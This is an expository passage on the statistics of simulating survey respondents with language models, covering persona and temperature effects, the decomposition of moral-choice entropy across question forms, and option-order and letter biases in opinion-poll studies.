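The last column assumes that one persona agrees with both items and the other with neither. Real respondents are less consistent. If the first persona had a 0.9 probability of agreeing with each item and the second had a 0.1 probability, each matching pair of answers would have a share of 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 41%, and each mixed pair would have a share of 9%.

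The test depends on which two answers belong together. If the researcher asks the two items in separate conversations under the same prompt, the draws are independent, so the researcher knows in advance that every pair of answers will have a 25% share, however the answers are matched. A draw could still stand for one member of a population on one item. But a questionnaire assembled from such draws doesn't describe a person with coherent opinions unless the prompt supplies a persona that links them.

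Asking both items in one conversation creates a real pairing, but the first answer then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the second. The probability of a pair is

P(first, second) = P(first) × P(second | first)

If people who want more respect for authority also tend to want obedient children, a model trained on their writing may give "agree" a higher probability after a first "agree". Its answers could then match the last column of the table exactly even if no persona was fixed before the first answer. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the original prompt already held a mixture of personas, though a researcher who only needs simulated questionnaires with realistic correlations may not care when the persona emerged.

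Response bias can also create matching pairs. Adding an item worded in the opposite direction helps detect this, since a respondent with a real opinion should agree with one wording and disagree with the other.

Equal shares don't rule out a population either. Four equally common personas with fixed opinions, one for each row of the table, would also produce 25% in each row. The two-item test can therefore detect a population only if its opinions on the two items are correlated. Asking the same item twice would still distinguish decided respondents from undecided ones, but in a shared conversation the model can repeat its earlier answer.

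### Whole questionnaires in fresh and shared contexts

Sühr and colleagues ran a much longer version of this comparison with three models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). They used the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire that measures five broad personality traits. Some runs used a fresh context for each item, while the others kept all the earlier items and the model's answers in the context.

The researchers also varied what distinguished one questionnaire from the next. In some settings, each questionnaire had its own persona. In another, there was no persona, but they seeded the first answer by setting it to one of the five options, and the model answered the other 59 items. Seeding only works in a shared context, because a fresh one would not contain the first answer. The remaining settings had neither a persona nor a seeded answer.

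| Difference between questionnaires | Fresh context for each item | Shared context |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Enough variance to analyse | Enough variance to analyse |
| Seeded first answer | Not applicable | Enough variance to analyse |
| Neither | Too little variance | Too little variance |

Factor analysis looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents, so it needs answers that differ between questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Without personas or seeding, most items had no variance at any of these temperatures.

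So sampling alone did not produce a population worth analysing for these models. A hundred questionnaires with the same answers could come from one respondent with fixed opinions or from a hundred who agree on nearly everything. In either case, the answers contain no variation for a factor analysis to explain.

The personas and seeded answers made the simulated answers vary, but without the structure of human answers. When people take the BFI-2, each item correlates mainly with other items on the same trait. None of the three models showed this clean pattern in any setting. Variation between simulated questionnaires is therefore not enough to show that the "respondents" differ in personality as people do.

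The shared context also made answers more uniform within a trait. Cronbach's alpha is higher when answers to the items on a scale are more strongly correlated. With personas, Llama 2's average alpha was 0.85 in fresh contexts and 0.94 in a shared one. The increase was small for GPT-4, from 0.90 to 0.92, and for GPT-3.5, from 0.70 to 0.72. With seeding and no personas, Llama 2 reached 0.96, compared with 0.87 for human answers, although the only planned difference between questionnaires was the first answer. A researcher who looked only at alpha might mistake the seeded runs for unusually coherent individuals. Sühr and colleagues warn against reading alpha as reliability here, because the factor model behind it fits the answers badly.

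Some of that coherence may come from a tendency to agree. In a separate experiment, Sühr and colleagues treated each model as one individual and compared its answers to items such as "I am extraverted" with its answers to their opposites. They scored both kinds of item in the same direction and subtracted one average from the other. On a five-point scale, the difference averaged close to 0 in a sample of about a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's tendency to agree was stronger than that of 89% of the people.

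### Temperature as a source of diversity

If sampling gives too little variance, an obvious remedy is to raise or vary the temperature. *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) used simulated participants to repeat experiments on how people interpret pronouns, for instance whether "she" means Ada or Eva after "Ada talked with Eva". Each participant was one run of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a random temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 and its earlier questions and answers kept in context.

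In experiment 1, the variance of the human responses was 0.055. It was 0.024 for runs with different temperatures and 0.017 for runs whose prompts instead gave each participant a name, gender and country. Both were significantly below the human variance, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their persona prompts were not well designed to bring out different linguistic backgrounds, so the comparison is weak evidence about personas in general.

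The later experiments varied only temperature because of the cost of running the model. In experiment 2a, the variance was 0.043 for the model and 0.034 for people, which was not a significant difference. In experiment 2b, it was 0.008 for the model and 0.020 for people. The same method therefore matched human spread in one experiment and fell well short in the other two. Even matching the spread would not make the model's runs equivalent to human participants, because temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely. Two runs at 0.2 and 1.0 start with the same most likely answer and differ in how often they give it, although their later answers may diverge as each run's earlier answers build up in its context.

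Newer studies have measured the effect of temperature on opinion surveys more directly. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) put 193 World Values Survey questions to Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. They drew 500 answers per question for each of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One version of the model received a persona prompt for the group, and another had extra training on Reddit posts from that group's forums.

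Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the average variance of the persona-prompted answers from 0.068 to 0.078, on a scale that adjusts for the range of each question. This brought the answers slightly closer to those of real respondents, but they still varied too little. The version with extra training had a variance of 0.104 even at a temperature of 0.6, and its answers often varied more than people's did. Changing the model's parameters through extra training therefore affected the variance much more than changing the temperature did.

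Higher temperatures also produced markedly more invalid answers, which the researchers couldn't match to any option. At temperature 0.9, which Williams and colleagues chose for their main analysis, 5% to 6% of the persona-prompted answers were invalid, depending on the group. Among the survey's human respondents, fewer than 3% of answers were missing in every group. Williams and colleagues treat an invalid answer like a person's non-response. This fits the population reading, but a bot that fails to follow the format hasn't declined to answer. On the individual reading, an invalid answer is another result of the same random process, and discarding it changes the answer distribution the researcher set out to measure.

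Williams and colleagues also tested whether opinions go together in the model as they do in people. They had sampled every item independently and so had no complete questionnaires to correlate, so they used the average answers of the ten groups instead. The pattern of correlations between questions across groups only weakly matched the human pattern, with a correlation of 0.16 for persona prompts and 0.09 for the version with extra training. Two random halves of the human data gave 0.999. They suggest an alternative in which each answer depends on the previous ones, so that a run yields a complete respondent. Answers could then be correlated across individuals, but earlier answers would also influence later ones.

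### More spread without a different mean

A higher temperature has another side effect on ordered scales. It moves probability from the favoured option to all the others, so the mean usually shifts towards the middle of the scale. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, propose a correction that changes the spread and keeps the mean. If pₖ is the original probability of option k and rₖ its value on the scale, the new probability is

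qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

The sign ∝ means the results still have to be divided by their sum. The first factor is the usual temperature adjustment. The second favours one end of the scale, and the researcher picks β to return the mean to its original value.

An invented example with five options shows the effect of doubling the temperature:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
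| Original | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 3.94 | 0.60 |
| Temperature doubled | 0.052 | 0.105 | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.234 | 3.66 | 1.22 |
| Doubled, mean restored (β = 0.25) | 0.026 | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.426 | 0.316 | 3.94 | 0.98 |

Without the correction, a researcher who raised the temperature to make the bots more diverse would also report a less favourable average opinion. If each draw counts as a person, this looks like a change in public opinion, although only the temperature has changed.

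Abels and colleagues tested the correction on models from several families, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. The personas briefly described the values of real World Values Survey respondents. Even with these detailed personas, the models' answers varied much less than human answers. To correct the answers to each question, the researchers used the temperature that worked best on all the other questions, which brought the distributions much closer to the human data.

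Adding spread this way is useful for estimating how a population would answer, but it doesn't make each draw a different respondent. The spread comes from a setting that the researchers fitted to human variance. That setting applies to each item separately, so a persona's unusual answer on one item carries no information about its answer on the next. Two methods could match the human variance on every item and still get completely different results on the two-item test.

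### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

The population reading also includes the empirical claim that the probabilities under a prompt resemble the shares in some group. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this first with artificial targets. They asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it returned A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

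A higher temperature could not fix this. In the softmax formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their raw scores and T is the temperature. A 70/30 split needs a gap of about 0.85 at temperature 1. On some targets the gap was more than 14, so the same split would need a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2.

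The model did much better when the researchers asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply. They measured the error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the target. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and ranged from 0.43 to 0.52 for the eight prompts that asked for one sample at a time.

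The problem is related to instruction tuning, the additional training that makes a model follow requests. Jang and colleagues compared three small instruction-tuned models with their untuned versions. Average errors were 0.19 to 0.20 for the untuned versions and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. Treating the option probabilities as a poll is therefore less far-fetched for an untuned model, although the untuned models also failed on the five-option targets with unequal shares.

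The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with 100 personas built from race, sex, age, education, income and party. To measure variation within a persona, they repeated 100 persona-question pairs 50 times each. In 57% of the pairs, all 50 answers were the same.

Jang and colleagues see a persona giving the same answer 50 times as a failure to sample. Whether it is one depends on what the persona represents. If it represents one person, the repetition looks like high reliability, since a real person with a firm opinion might also give the same answer every time. But many people share the persona's six demographic attributes, and they disagree with one another. If the persona represents all of them, a single answer leaves out most of their differences.

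The comparison with human data doesn't depend on how a persona should behave when asked repeatedly. Even if each persona had fixed opinions, 100 suitable personas should together come close to the population's answers. The pooled persona answers had an average error of 0.46. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question gave 0.48, so a poor selection of personas doesn't explain the error. Asking the model once for the population's answer distribution, without any persona, gave an error of 0.22.

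Jang and colleagues found the same preference for particular "random" numbers in five model families besides GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. On another 24 survey questions with two to four options, three open models also described the distribution of answers more accurately than they sampled from it, although the gap was smaller, with errors of 0.18 to 0.20 when describing and 0.25 to 0.36 when sampling. However, a good description doesn't supply individual respondents, because it gives the share for each answer to one question but not which answers to different questions would come from the same person.

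### Thirty runs as thirty participants

Recent studies still use the word "participant" for repeated runs. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing various sums of money would feel, from −50 to +50. For each model and condition they simulated 30 "LLM-participants". Each was an independent series of calls with its own seed, a number from 0 to 29 that determined the question order and similar details. All received the same short instruction saying that they were taking part in a study of decision-making, and none had an individual persona.

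What a participant is depends on the condition. In the first condition, it is a labelled batch of draws. The model rated each of 40 sums twice, each time in a separate prompt. All 30 participants rated the same sums, and the order couldn't matter because no prompt contained earlier sums. Shuffling the ratings of a £5 win among the participants would therefore produce equally valid data.

Across nine models, Marks and Vollberg found that the fitted scale of feeling was larger for gains than for losses in 210 of 270 participants, or 78%. The remaining 22% can only reflect differences between the models and sampling noise in the fitted curves, whereas in a study of people the same result would suggest that roughly a fifth of them lack the asymmetry.

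In another condition, Marks and Vollberg included the model's own previous answers in the prompt. They tested GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, and described each participant's ratings with a curve in which feeling grows with the amount of money raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, while an exponent near 0 gives almost the same rating to small and large sums. With separate prompts, the exponent was between about 0.16 and 0.20 for both models. When the prompt included earlier answers, it rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 on average, and participants differed markedly, with some curves nearly straight and others close to a step.

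These participants are closer to being different respondents, because each one's ratings depend on a history that the others don't share. For example, if a run gives a £1 win a rating of 40, that leaves little room on the scale for £12, which may affect all its later ratings. The differences between participants are therefore more than noise on single answers, but they arose during the questionnaire, from the same prompt, and would not carry over to a new conversation without the old answers.

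The order of the sums also varied with the seed, which makes the differences between participants harder to explain. A participant with a nearly straight line may have had unusual early draws, or may have started with sums that were easy to compare. Running each seed several times would separate these explanations. If runs with the same seed differed as much as runs with different seeds, question order could not explain the differences between participants.

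## Averaging wording and option order into one moral belief

A study can count a whole model as one respondent, whatever form the question takes, which is the opposite of counting every run as a participant. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a survey of 28 language models. To find which action a model prefers regardless of exact wording, they asked each question in six forms and averaged the answers. This treats differences between forms as variation within one respondent.

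### From 60 answers to one probability

The models came from seven companies and ranged from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. Each of the 1,367 scenarios offered two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action was clearly better, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or run them over. The other 680 were high-ambiguity. In one, a terminally ill mother asks for help ending her life, and the choice is whether to assist.

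The six question forms combined three templates with two orders of the actions. One template asked the model for a letter, one asked it to repeat the action it preferred, and one asked it to compare the two actions. Scherrer and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and asked each question in a fresh context. They drew 5 answers per form for low-ambiguity scenarios and 10 for high-ambiguity ones, or 30 and 60 answers per scenario, for a total of about 61,000 per model.

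Their first measure is the probability of an action under one form. Many different texts can express the same choice, so this is the total probability of all the texts that do. In practice, they estimated it as the share of valid sampled answers that chose the action. If p_z is the probability of action 1 under form z, the second measure is the average over the six forms:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆)/6

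Scherrer and colleagues call p̄ the marginal action likelihood. They chose to weight all question forms equally. Ideally the weights would reflect how often users ask in each form, but nobody has a good model of that, so they leave the choice of weights to the analyst and note that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

The remaining measures use entropy, which describes how uncertain a choice is. For two actions, it is

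H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses each half the time. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72. Scherrer and colleagues calculate the entropy of the average, H(p̄), and the average of the six entropies H(p_z). They also calculate how far each form's probabilities lie from the average, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

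D_z = p_z log₂(p_z/p̄) + (1 − p_z) log₂[(1 − p_z)/(1 − p̄)]

D_z is 0 when form z matches the average exactly. The mean of D_z over the six forms measures inconsistency, and the paper reports 1 minus this mean as question-form consistency.

These measures fit together. Writing each logarithm of a ratio as a difference gives

D_z = −H(p_z) − p_z log₂ p̄ − (1 − p_z) log₂(1 − p̄)

Averaging over the forms turns p_z into p̄ in the last two terms, which then add up to H(p̄). The mean of D_z is therefore H(p̄) minus the mean of H(p_z), or

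H(p̄) = mean of H(p_z) + mean of D_z

The total entropy is the sum of a within-form part and a between-form part, just as the law of total variance split the spread of the 2,000 invented answers. The between-form part is the mutual information between form and answer, which *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) defines as how much knowing one reveals about the other.

### Two models with the same average

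Suppose two models both have an average probability of 0.5 of assisting in the scenario about the dying mother. The first has a probability of 0.5 under every form. The second always refuses under three forms and always assists under the other three. The table adds a less extreme third model.

| Probability of refusing to assist | Average | Total entropy | Within forms | Between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
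| 0.5 under all six forms | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 under three forms, 0 under three | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 under three forms, 0.1 under three | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Neither the average nor its entropy distinguishes these models. The first is undecided however the researcher asks. The second might always pick the action listed first, in which case its average is 0.5 because each action is listed first half the time, and the average doesn't measure a view on assisted suicide.

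The two models would also differ if the researcher repeated the survey. If the researcher asks again in the same form, the first model repeats its earlier answer half the time and the second model always does. If the researcher picks a new form at random each time, both models repeat their earlier answer half the time. With 60 answers, the standard error of the first model's average is √(0.25/60) = 0.065. The second model's is 0 if the researcher only cares about these six forms, and about 0.5/√6 = 0.20 if the forms are a random sample from a larger set. A researcher who counted each form as a respondent would describe the second model as a polarized group of six.

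Scherrer and colleagues used the two parts to explain why six of the smallest models were unusually uncertain even in low-ambiguity scenarios. Three of them, from OpenAI, were fairly certain under any one form but changed their answers between forms. The researchers read the responses and found that both the order of the actions and the template made a difference. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were about equally uncertain under every form. An average near 0.5 therefore came from sensitivity to the prompt in the OpenAI models and from indecision in the others.

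The paper classes a model as uncertain if its within-form part is above 0.7 and as inconsistent if its between-form part is above 0.4. With two actions, the parts cannot add up to more than 1, so no model can exceed both thresholds. A very uncertain model can't have a high inconsistency score, so its consistency shouldn't count as evidence that it understands the question.

Small samples also inflate the between-form part. If a model's true probability is 0.5 under all six forms, the true between-form part is 0. But five draws from each form will rarely give six equal shares, so the expected estimate is about 0.14. With ten draws per form, it is about 0.06. These errors are too small to cross the 0.4 threshold by themselves, but they matter when comparing two fairly consistent models.

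### When the average describes one belief

Averaging makes sense if the six forms ask the same question and the set is balanced, so that a response bias pushes towards each action equally often. Listing the actions in both orders balances a preference for the first position. Yes-or-no questions also need balancing. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which language models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas. If one form asks whether the model prefers refusing over assisting, another has to ask whether it prefers assisting over refusing, or the tendency to say "no" will look like support for assisted suicide.

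Averaging over a balanced set doesn't fully remove a bias. Suppose a model's score for refusing is 1 point higher than its score for assisting, which gives refusing a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, and that whichever action comes first gets 3 extra points. Refusing then has a probability of 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. The average still shows a preference for refusing, but a much weaker one than 0.73. Averaging the score gaps, 4 and −2, would recover the original 1 point, but this requires access to the model's token probabilities.

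Missing answers can distort the average too. Scherrer and colleagues excluded invalid answers and set a form's probability to 0.5 if it produced no valid ones. Suppose a model always chooses action 1 under three forms and never gives a valid answer under the other three. Its average is 0.75, and the rule for missing answers alone produces a within-form entropy of 0.5 and a between-form entropy of 0.31.

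Researchers must judge whether two forms ask the same question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models dilemmas with two original actions and two alternatives that tried to avoid the conflict. The main prompt told the models to consider ethics, feasibility and whether an option resolved the conflict. When a neutral prompt left these criteria out, all 12 models chose the alternatives less often. Asking which option best resolves a conflict is different from asking for a choice, and an average over the two prompts would depend on how many of each kind the researcher wrote.

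The answer format can also change the question. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o rarely chose an action based on sanctity when it had several moral values to choose from, but agreed with such actions comparatively often when shown them one at a time. Finding an action acceptable is compatible with preferring another. Because the first format measures priority and the second measures approval, an average of the two would measure neither.

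A rewording can also change who seems to be speaking. Every scenario in Scherrer and colleagues' survey casts the model in a role, such as a driver or the leader of a revolution, but the role is the same in all six forms, so it cannot cause differences between them. Some of the models refused to answer certain scenarios, so the researchers told them not to reply that they were language models and couldn't answer moral questions, which they found was enough to get answers. The instruction may also have made the models more likely to answer as a person would, in which case the average describes an implied persona's beliefs. Comparing the six forms would not reveal this effect if they all contained the instruction.

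### Relabelling the cases

Renaming the options is a good test of averaging, because a new label shouldn't change a moral question. Oh and Demberg (2025) tried this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They repeated Takemoto's study, which used dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Takemoto had found that language models largely shared human preferences, such as saving more people rather than fewer.

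Oh and Demberg put 50,000 dilemmas to a small version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and closely reproduced Takemoto's results for that model. Switching the option labels to "(A)" and "(B)" then reversed almost all of the model's estimated preferences, including those about age, sex and the number of people. With the new labels, nearly every valid answer was "(B)".

A model that always answers "(B)" should show no moral preference, provided each kind of person is equally likely to appear in either case. Takemoto's method of generating dilemmas didn't ensure this. In dilemmas that varied the number of people, the first case favoured the larger group 75% of the time. In those that varied age, it favoured the elderly 76% of the time. A model with no view on group size or age would therefore seem to value large groups and old people if it leaned towards the first case, and to have the opposite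 values if it leaned towards the second.

Lin presents the reversal as a challenge to findings on GPT models, but Oh and Demberg observed it in Llama 2 and ran their prompt variants only on open models. Their evidence against the GPT results comes from balanced dilemmas, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed preferences on several attributes, but many of these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported.

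Balancing the dilemmas removes the false preferences from the average, and the entropy split then shows the label bias. If a model always picks the second case, its probability of saving the larger group is 1 when that group is in the second case and 0 when it is in the first, so the average is 0.5 and all the entropy lies between forms. The suggestion in an earlier section that a change of format may bring out a different persona is unconvincing here, because a different character would have different views on whom to save, but these answers hardly depended on the people in the dilemma.

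The balanced experiment also compared 16 prompts, made up of eight versions with each pair of labels. The most robust of the four models was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from 2024. These are the shares of its answers that differed from those under the original prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Double bar between the instruction and the cases | 11% |
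| "Can you respond with one word only?" | 11% |
| "Better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving" | 14% |
| Cases in the opposite order | 19% |
| "(A)" and "(B)" as labels | 20% |
| "Case 2" listed before "Case 1" | 37% |

Only 12.6% of the dilemmas got the same answer under all 16 prompts. This figure overstates the effect of changing the prompt, because Oh and Demberg sampled at temperature 0.6 and some answers would have changed anyway. If the model had an 88% chance of giving its usual answer under every prompt, 13% of dilemmas would get 16 matching answers. But the answers to any two prompts would then differ 21% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 11% to 37%, so sampling noise cannot explain all the variation. Drawing several answers per prompt, as Scherrer and colleagues did, would have let the researchers separate sampling noise from the effect of the prompt.

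The number of answers a prompt change alters doesn't show whether it changed the question's meaning. Listing "Case 2" first altered 37% of the answers, although the order had no bearing on whom the car should save. Asking which case is "better for you" altered only 14%, but that is arguably a question about the respondent's own interests instead of the right rule for cars. An average over all 16 prompts would treat both as rewordings of one question. Researchers have to decide which prompts are equivalent by reading them, before they look at the answers.

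### Repeating the survey on newer models

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) reused 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios from 2023, some slightly edited. They tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on these scenarios in November 2025. They kept the six forms, the ten draws per form and the temperature of 1, and switched off the models' reasoning. They also wrote versions with added context and compared these with the originals instead of including them in the average.

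In 2023, most models had averages near 0.5 on high-ambiguity scenarios, but newer models showed much clearer preferences. Sauter and Schirmer found that the averages of recent and larger models cluster near 0 and 1, usually in favor of following the moral rule, while those of older models such as Llama 2 are more spread out.

Sauter and Schirmer used the averages to remove the effect of the forms and didn't measure inconsistency between them, but the averages limit how large it can be. If a model completely reversed its answer under one of the six forms, its average could not be below 1/6 or above 5/6. The split gives a more general limit, because the between-form part cannot exceed the total entropy. That part can be as high as 1 at an average of 0.5, but no higher than 0.29 at 0.95 and 0.08 at 0.99. Inconsistency between these six forms is therefore small wherever a new model's average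 is close to 0 or 1. It has probably fallen since 2023, though this is inferred from the averages and doesn't cover other rewordings.

The limit doesn't help with scenarios whose averages remain near 0.5. Sauter and Schirmer measure the share of these scenarios for each model and treat a high share as a sign of unstable preferences. But they average over the forms first, so a scenario counts as ambiguous whether the model gives mixed answers under every form or reverses its answer when the order of the actions changes.

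Other recent studies measure only variation within a form, across repeats of the same prompt. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 were generally consistent, with o3 varying the most. It uses Scherrer and colleagues' term "marginal action entropy" but calculates it from six repeats of the same prompt, so a model that always picks the first action would score 0, which means perfect consistency. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations each question ten times per condition. The median share of answers that matched a model's most common one ranged from 63% to 84% across questions.

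In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli (2025) tested 24 models on 70 ethical vignettes with varied context and framing, and found that larger models were generally more consistent. Some of these variations may change the moral question, so a different answer isn't necessarily an error. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) presents every pair of wrongdoings in both orders to control for known position biases, but it uses only one wording, so it cannot show how much its rankings depend on that wording.

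## Option order when answer probabilities are read as an opinion poll

Soatto treated GPT-3's option probabilities as a poll of bots. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a method that many later studies copied. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they read the probability of each option letter at the answer position, left out any option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They call the result the model's opinion distribution. A value of 0.60 for "a great deal" counts like 60% of a human sample giving that answer.

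Santurkar and colleagues compared these distributions with the answers of all the Pew respondents and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Their distance measure, the 1-Wasserstein distance, is the average number of scale steps that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N ordered options, they define alignment as

alignment = 1 − distance/(N − 1)

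and average it over the questions. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model with all its probability on the next option has an alignment of 0.67, and a model with all of it on the last option has an alignment of 0.

The answer probabilities from one prompt thus stand for the opinions of a whole population. Santurkar and colleagues claim only that a model's answers reflect the opinions of the people involved in designing it, not that the model has opinions of its own. They listed the options in Pew's order, which keeps the scale intact, and report that their results held when they permuted the options.

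### A 60% majority that follows the letter

Suppose a model has no view on whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, but its raw score for the token "A" is always 0.41 higher than its score for "B". At temperature 1, A has a probability of 0.60. If the researcher lists "agree" as option A, 60% of the public the model represents seem to favor greater respect for authority. If "agree" is option B, 60% seem to be against it. The average probability of "agree" over both orders is 50%.

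The table also includes a model with a view but no letter preference, and a model with both. The letter preference accounts for 0.41 points of raw score whether or not the model has a view.

| Share of "agree" | "Agree" is A | "Agree" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the letter A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Prefers to agree | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefers both | 69% | 50% | 60% |

A researcher who uses only the first option order cannot tell the first two models apart, and sampling more answers makes the false majority look more certain. The 95% interval for the first model would be about 57% to 63% with 1,000 draws and 59.7% to 60.3% with 100,000, and both intervals exclude 50%.

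The order effect is also easy to miss in a table of variance components, because it reverses the first model's majority but accounts for only 4% of the variance in its answers. With "agree" coded as 1 and "disagree" as 0, that variance is 0.25 over both orders, of which 0.24 is sampling noise within an order and 0.01 is variance between the orders.

A letter preference is error whether the model counts as one respondent or as a population. If it is one respondent, its opinion about authority cannot depend on which letter is next to "agree". If it is a population, at least 20% of its members would have to change sides whenever the researcher swaps the two options. This could happen if 40% always agreed, 40% always disagreed, and 20% picked A regardless of the question. But the last group's answers contain no information about authority, so a pollster would want to remove their effect. The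 preference would be worth measuring only in a study of response bias.

### Census questions with shuffled options

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested how much such preferences affect real results. They asked models 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and compared the answers with those of about 3.2 million people. The questions ask about facts such as sex, health insurance and employment, and they are a useful test because the true distributions differ so much. People split almost evenly on sex, but most answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past 12 months.

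The 43 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. To measure how evenly a model spread its probability across the options, the researchers divided the entropy of its answers by the highest possible entropy, so 1 means all options are equally likely. With options in the census order, this ratio depended much more on the model than on the question. It rose with model size on every question, regardless of how uneven the human answers were.

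They then kept the letters in alphabetical order and assigned the answers to them in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders for long lists. For OpenAI's models they used at most 50 orders because of the cost. A model without order or label effects would pick each letter equally often. The researchers define A-bias as the excess over that share:

A-bias = P(the model picks "A") − 1/k

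where k is the number of options. The letter-preferring model in the example has an A-bias of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give almost all their probability to one letter, and instruction tuning made little difference. On the question about sex, reversing the two options could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

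Once the researchers averaged over the option orders, the base models (those without instruction tuning) no longer appeared to represent particular populations. Their answers were split almost evenly among the options on every question (relative entropy close to 1), whatever the model's size. If these answers were a poll, about half of the respondents would have given birth in the past year. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but most were no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

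Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test on Pew's opinion questions and two international surveys, leaving out OpenAI's models. Every model's answers were closer to an even split than to any demographic group's answers. This may explain many findings about whom a model represents, because a model with evenly split answers is closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 55/45 and another 80/20, a model at 50/50 is 5 points from the first and 30 from the second, although it has no more in common with one than with the other.

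This fits what Santurkar and colleagues found. The base models they tested were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Roman Catholic. Within income, ideology and religion, these groups' answers are the most evenly spread across the options. The models poorly represented people aged 65 and over and widowed people, whose answers are the least evenly spread within age and marital status.

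It also explains how the original results could hold when the option order changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared better aligned with more evenly divided groups both before and after the options were shuffled. The ranking of groups is therefore robust, but it mostly reflects how evenly divided each group is. Differences between models that seemed clear in the original order largely vanished after shuffling.

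Answers are not always evenly split, though. Sauter and Schirmer averaged over both option orders in their moral survey and still found averages near 0 and 1 for recent models.

### How people's order effects differ

People's answers depend on option order too. If a human survey used one fixed order, its results contain an order effect that a faithful simulation should arguably reproduce. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites survey research in which people favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. A model that showed the same pattern would have learned a real feature of how people answer surveys.

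Order effects are often much larger in models than in people. Williams and colleagues describe the human effects as generally modest, but when they reversed the answer scales for Phi-3-mini, its mean answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They suspect that the model's small size was one reason for the large shift. To limit the effect on their main results, they reversed the scale for half of the draws.

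Order effects also have a different source in models than in people. A person who favours the first option responds to its place in the list, and would presumably still favour it if it were labelled B. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled letters and places separately in several open models, so that "B. Male" could come before "A. Female". Both mattered, but the preference for the letter A was usually stronger than the preference for first place, particularly in small models. When they relabelled B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead, probably because "A" and "I" often begin English sentences. Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, weakened the letter preference somewhat but strengthened the effect of position.

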